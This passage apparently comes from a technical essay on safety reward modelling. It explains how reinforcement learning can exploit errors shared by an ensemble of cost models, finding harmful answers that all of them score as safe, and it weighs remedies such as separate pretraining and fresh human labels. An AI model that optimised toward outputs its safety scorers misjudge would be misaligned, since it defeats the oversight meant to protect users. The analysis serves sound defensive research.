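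Training against the harm score makes shared errors more common in practice. Suppose one in a thousand possible answers to a dangerous request is harmful, but every cost model scores it as safe. A single random answer will rarely be one of these, but a search through 1,000 answers has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. Reinforcement learning searches through many more answers. A penalty on disagreement steers it away only from answers on which the models differ, so it can still find harmful answers that they all score as safe.

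Sharing features across the ensemble does less harm when the ensemble is used only to choose which examples to label. Melo and colleagues needed a third fewer labels even with frozen features, because choosing examples takes only a rough ranking and a poor choice wastes just one label. Setting a safety limit also requires knowing the size of the error.

Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several smaller language models separately, which would address the cause but lose some of the accuracy of one large model. The other remedy is to collect new labels on the answers the trained model produces, as in Safe RLHF's three rounds. Annotators who read those answers can find an error that all the cost models share, unless the annotators make the same error.
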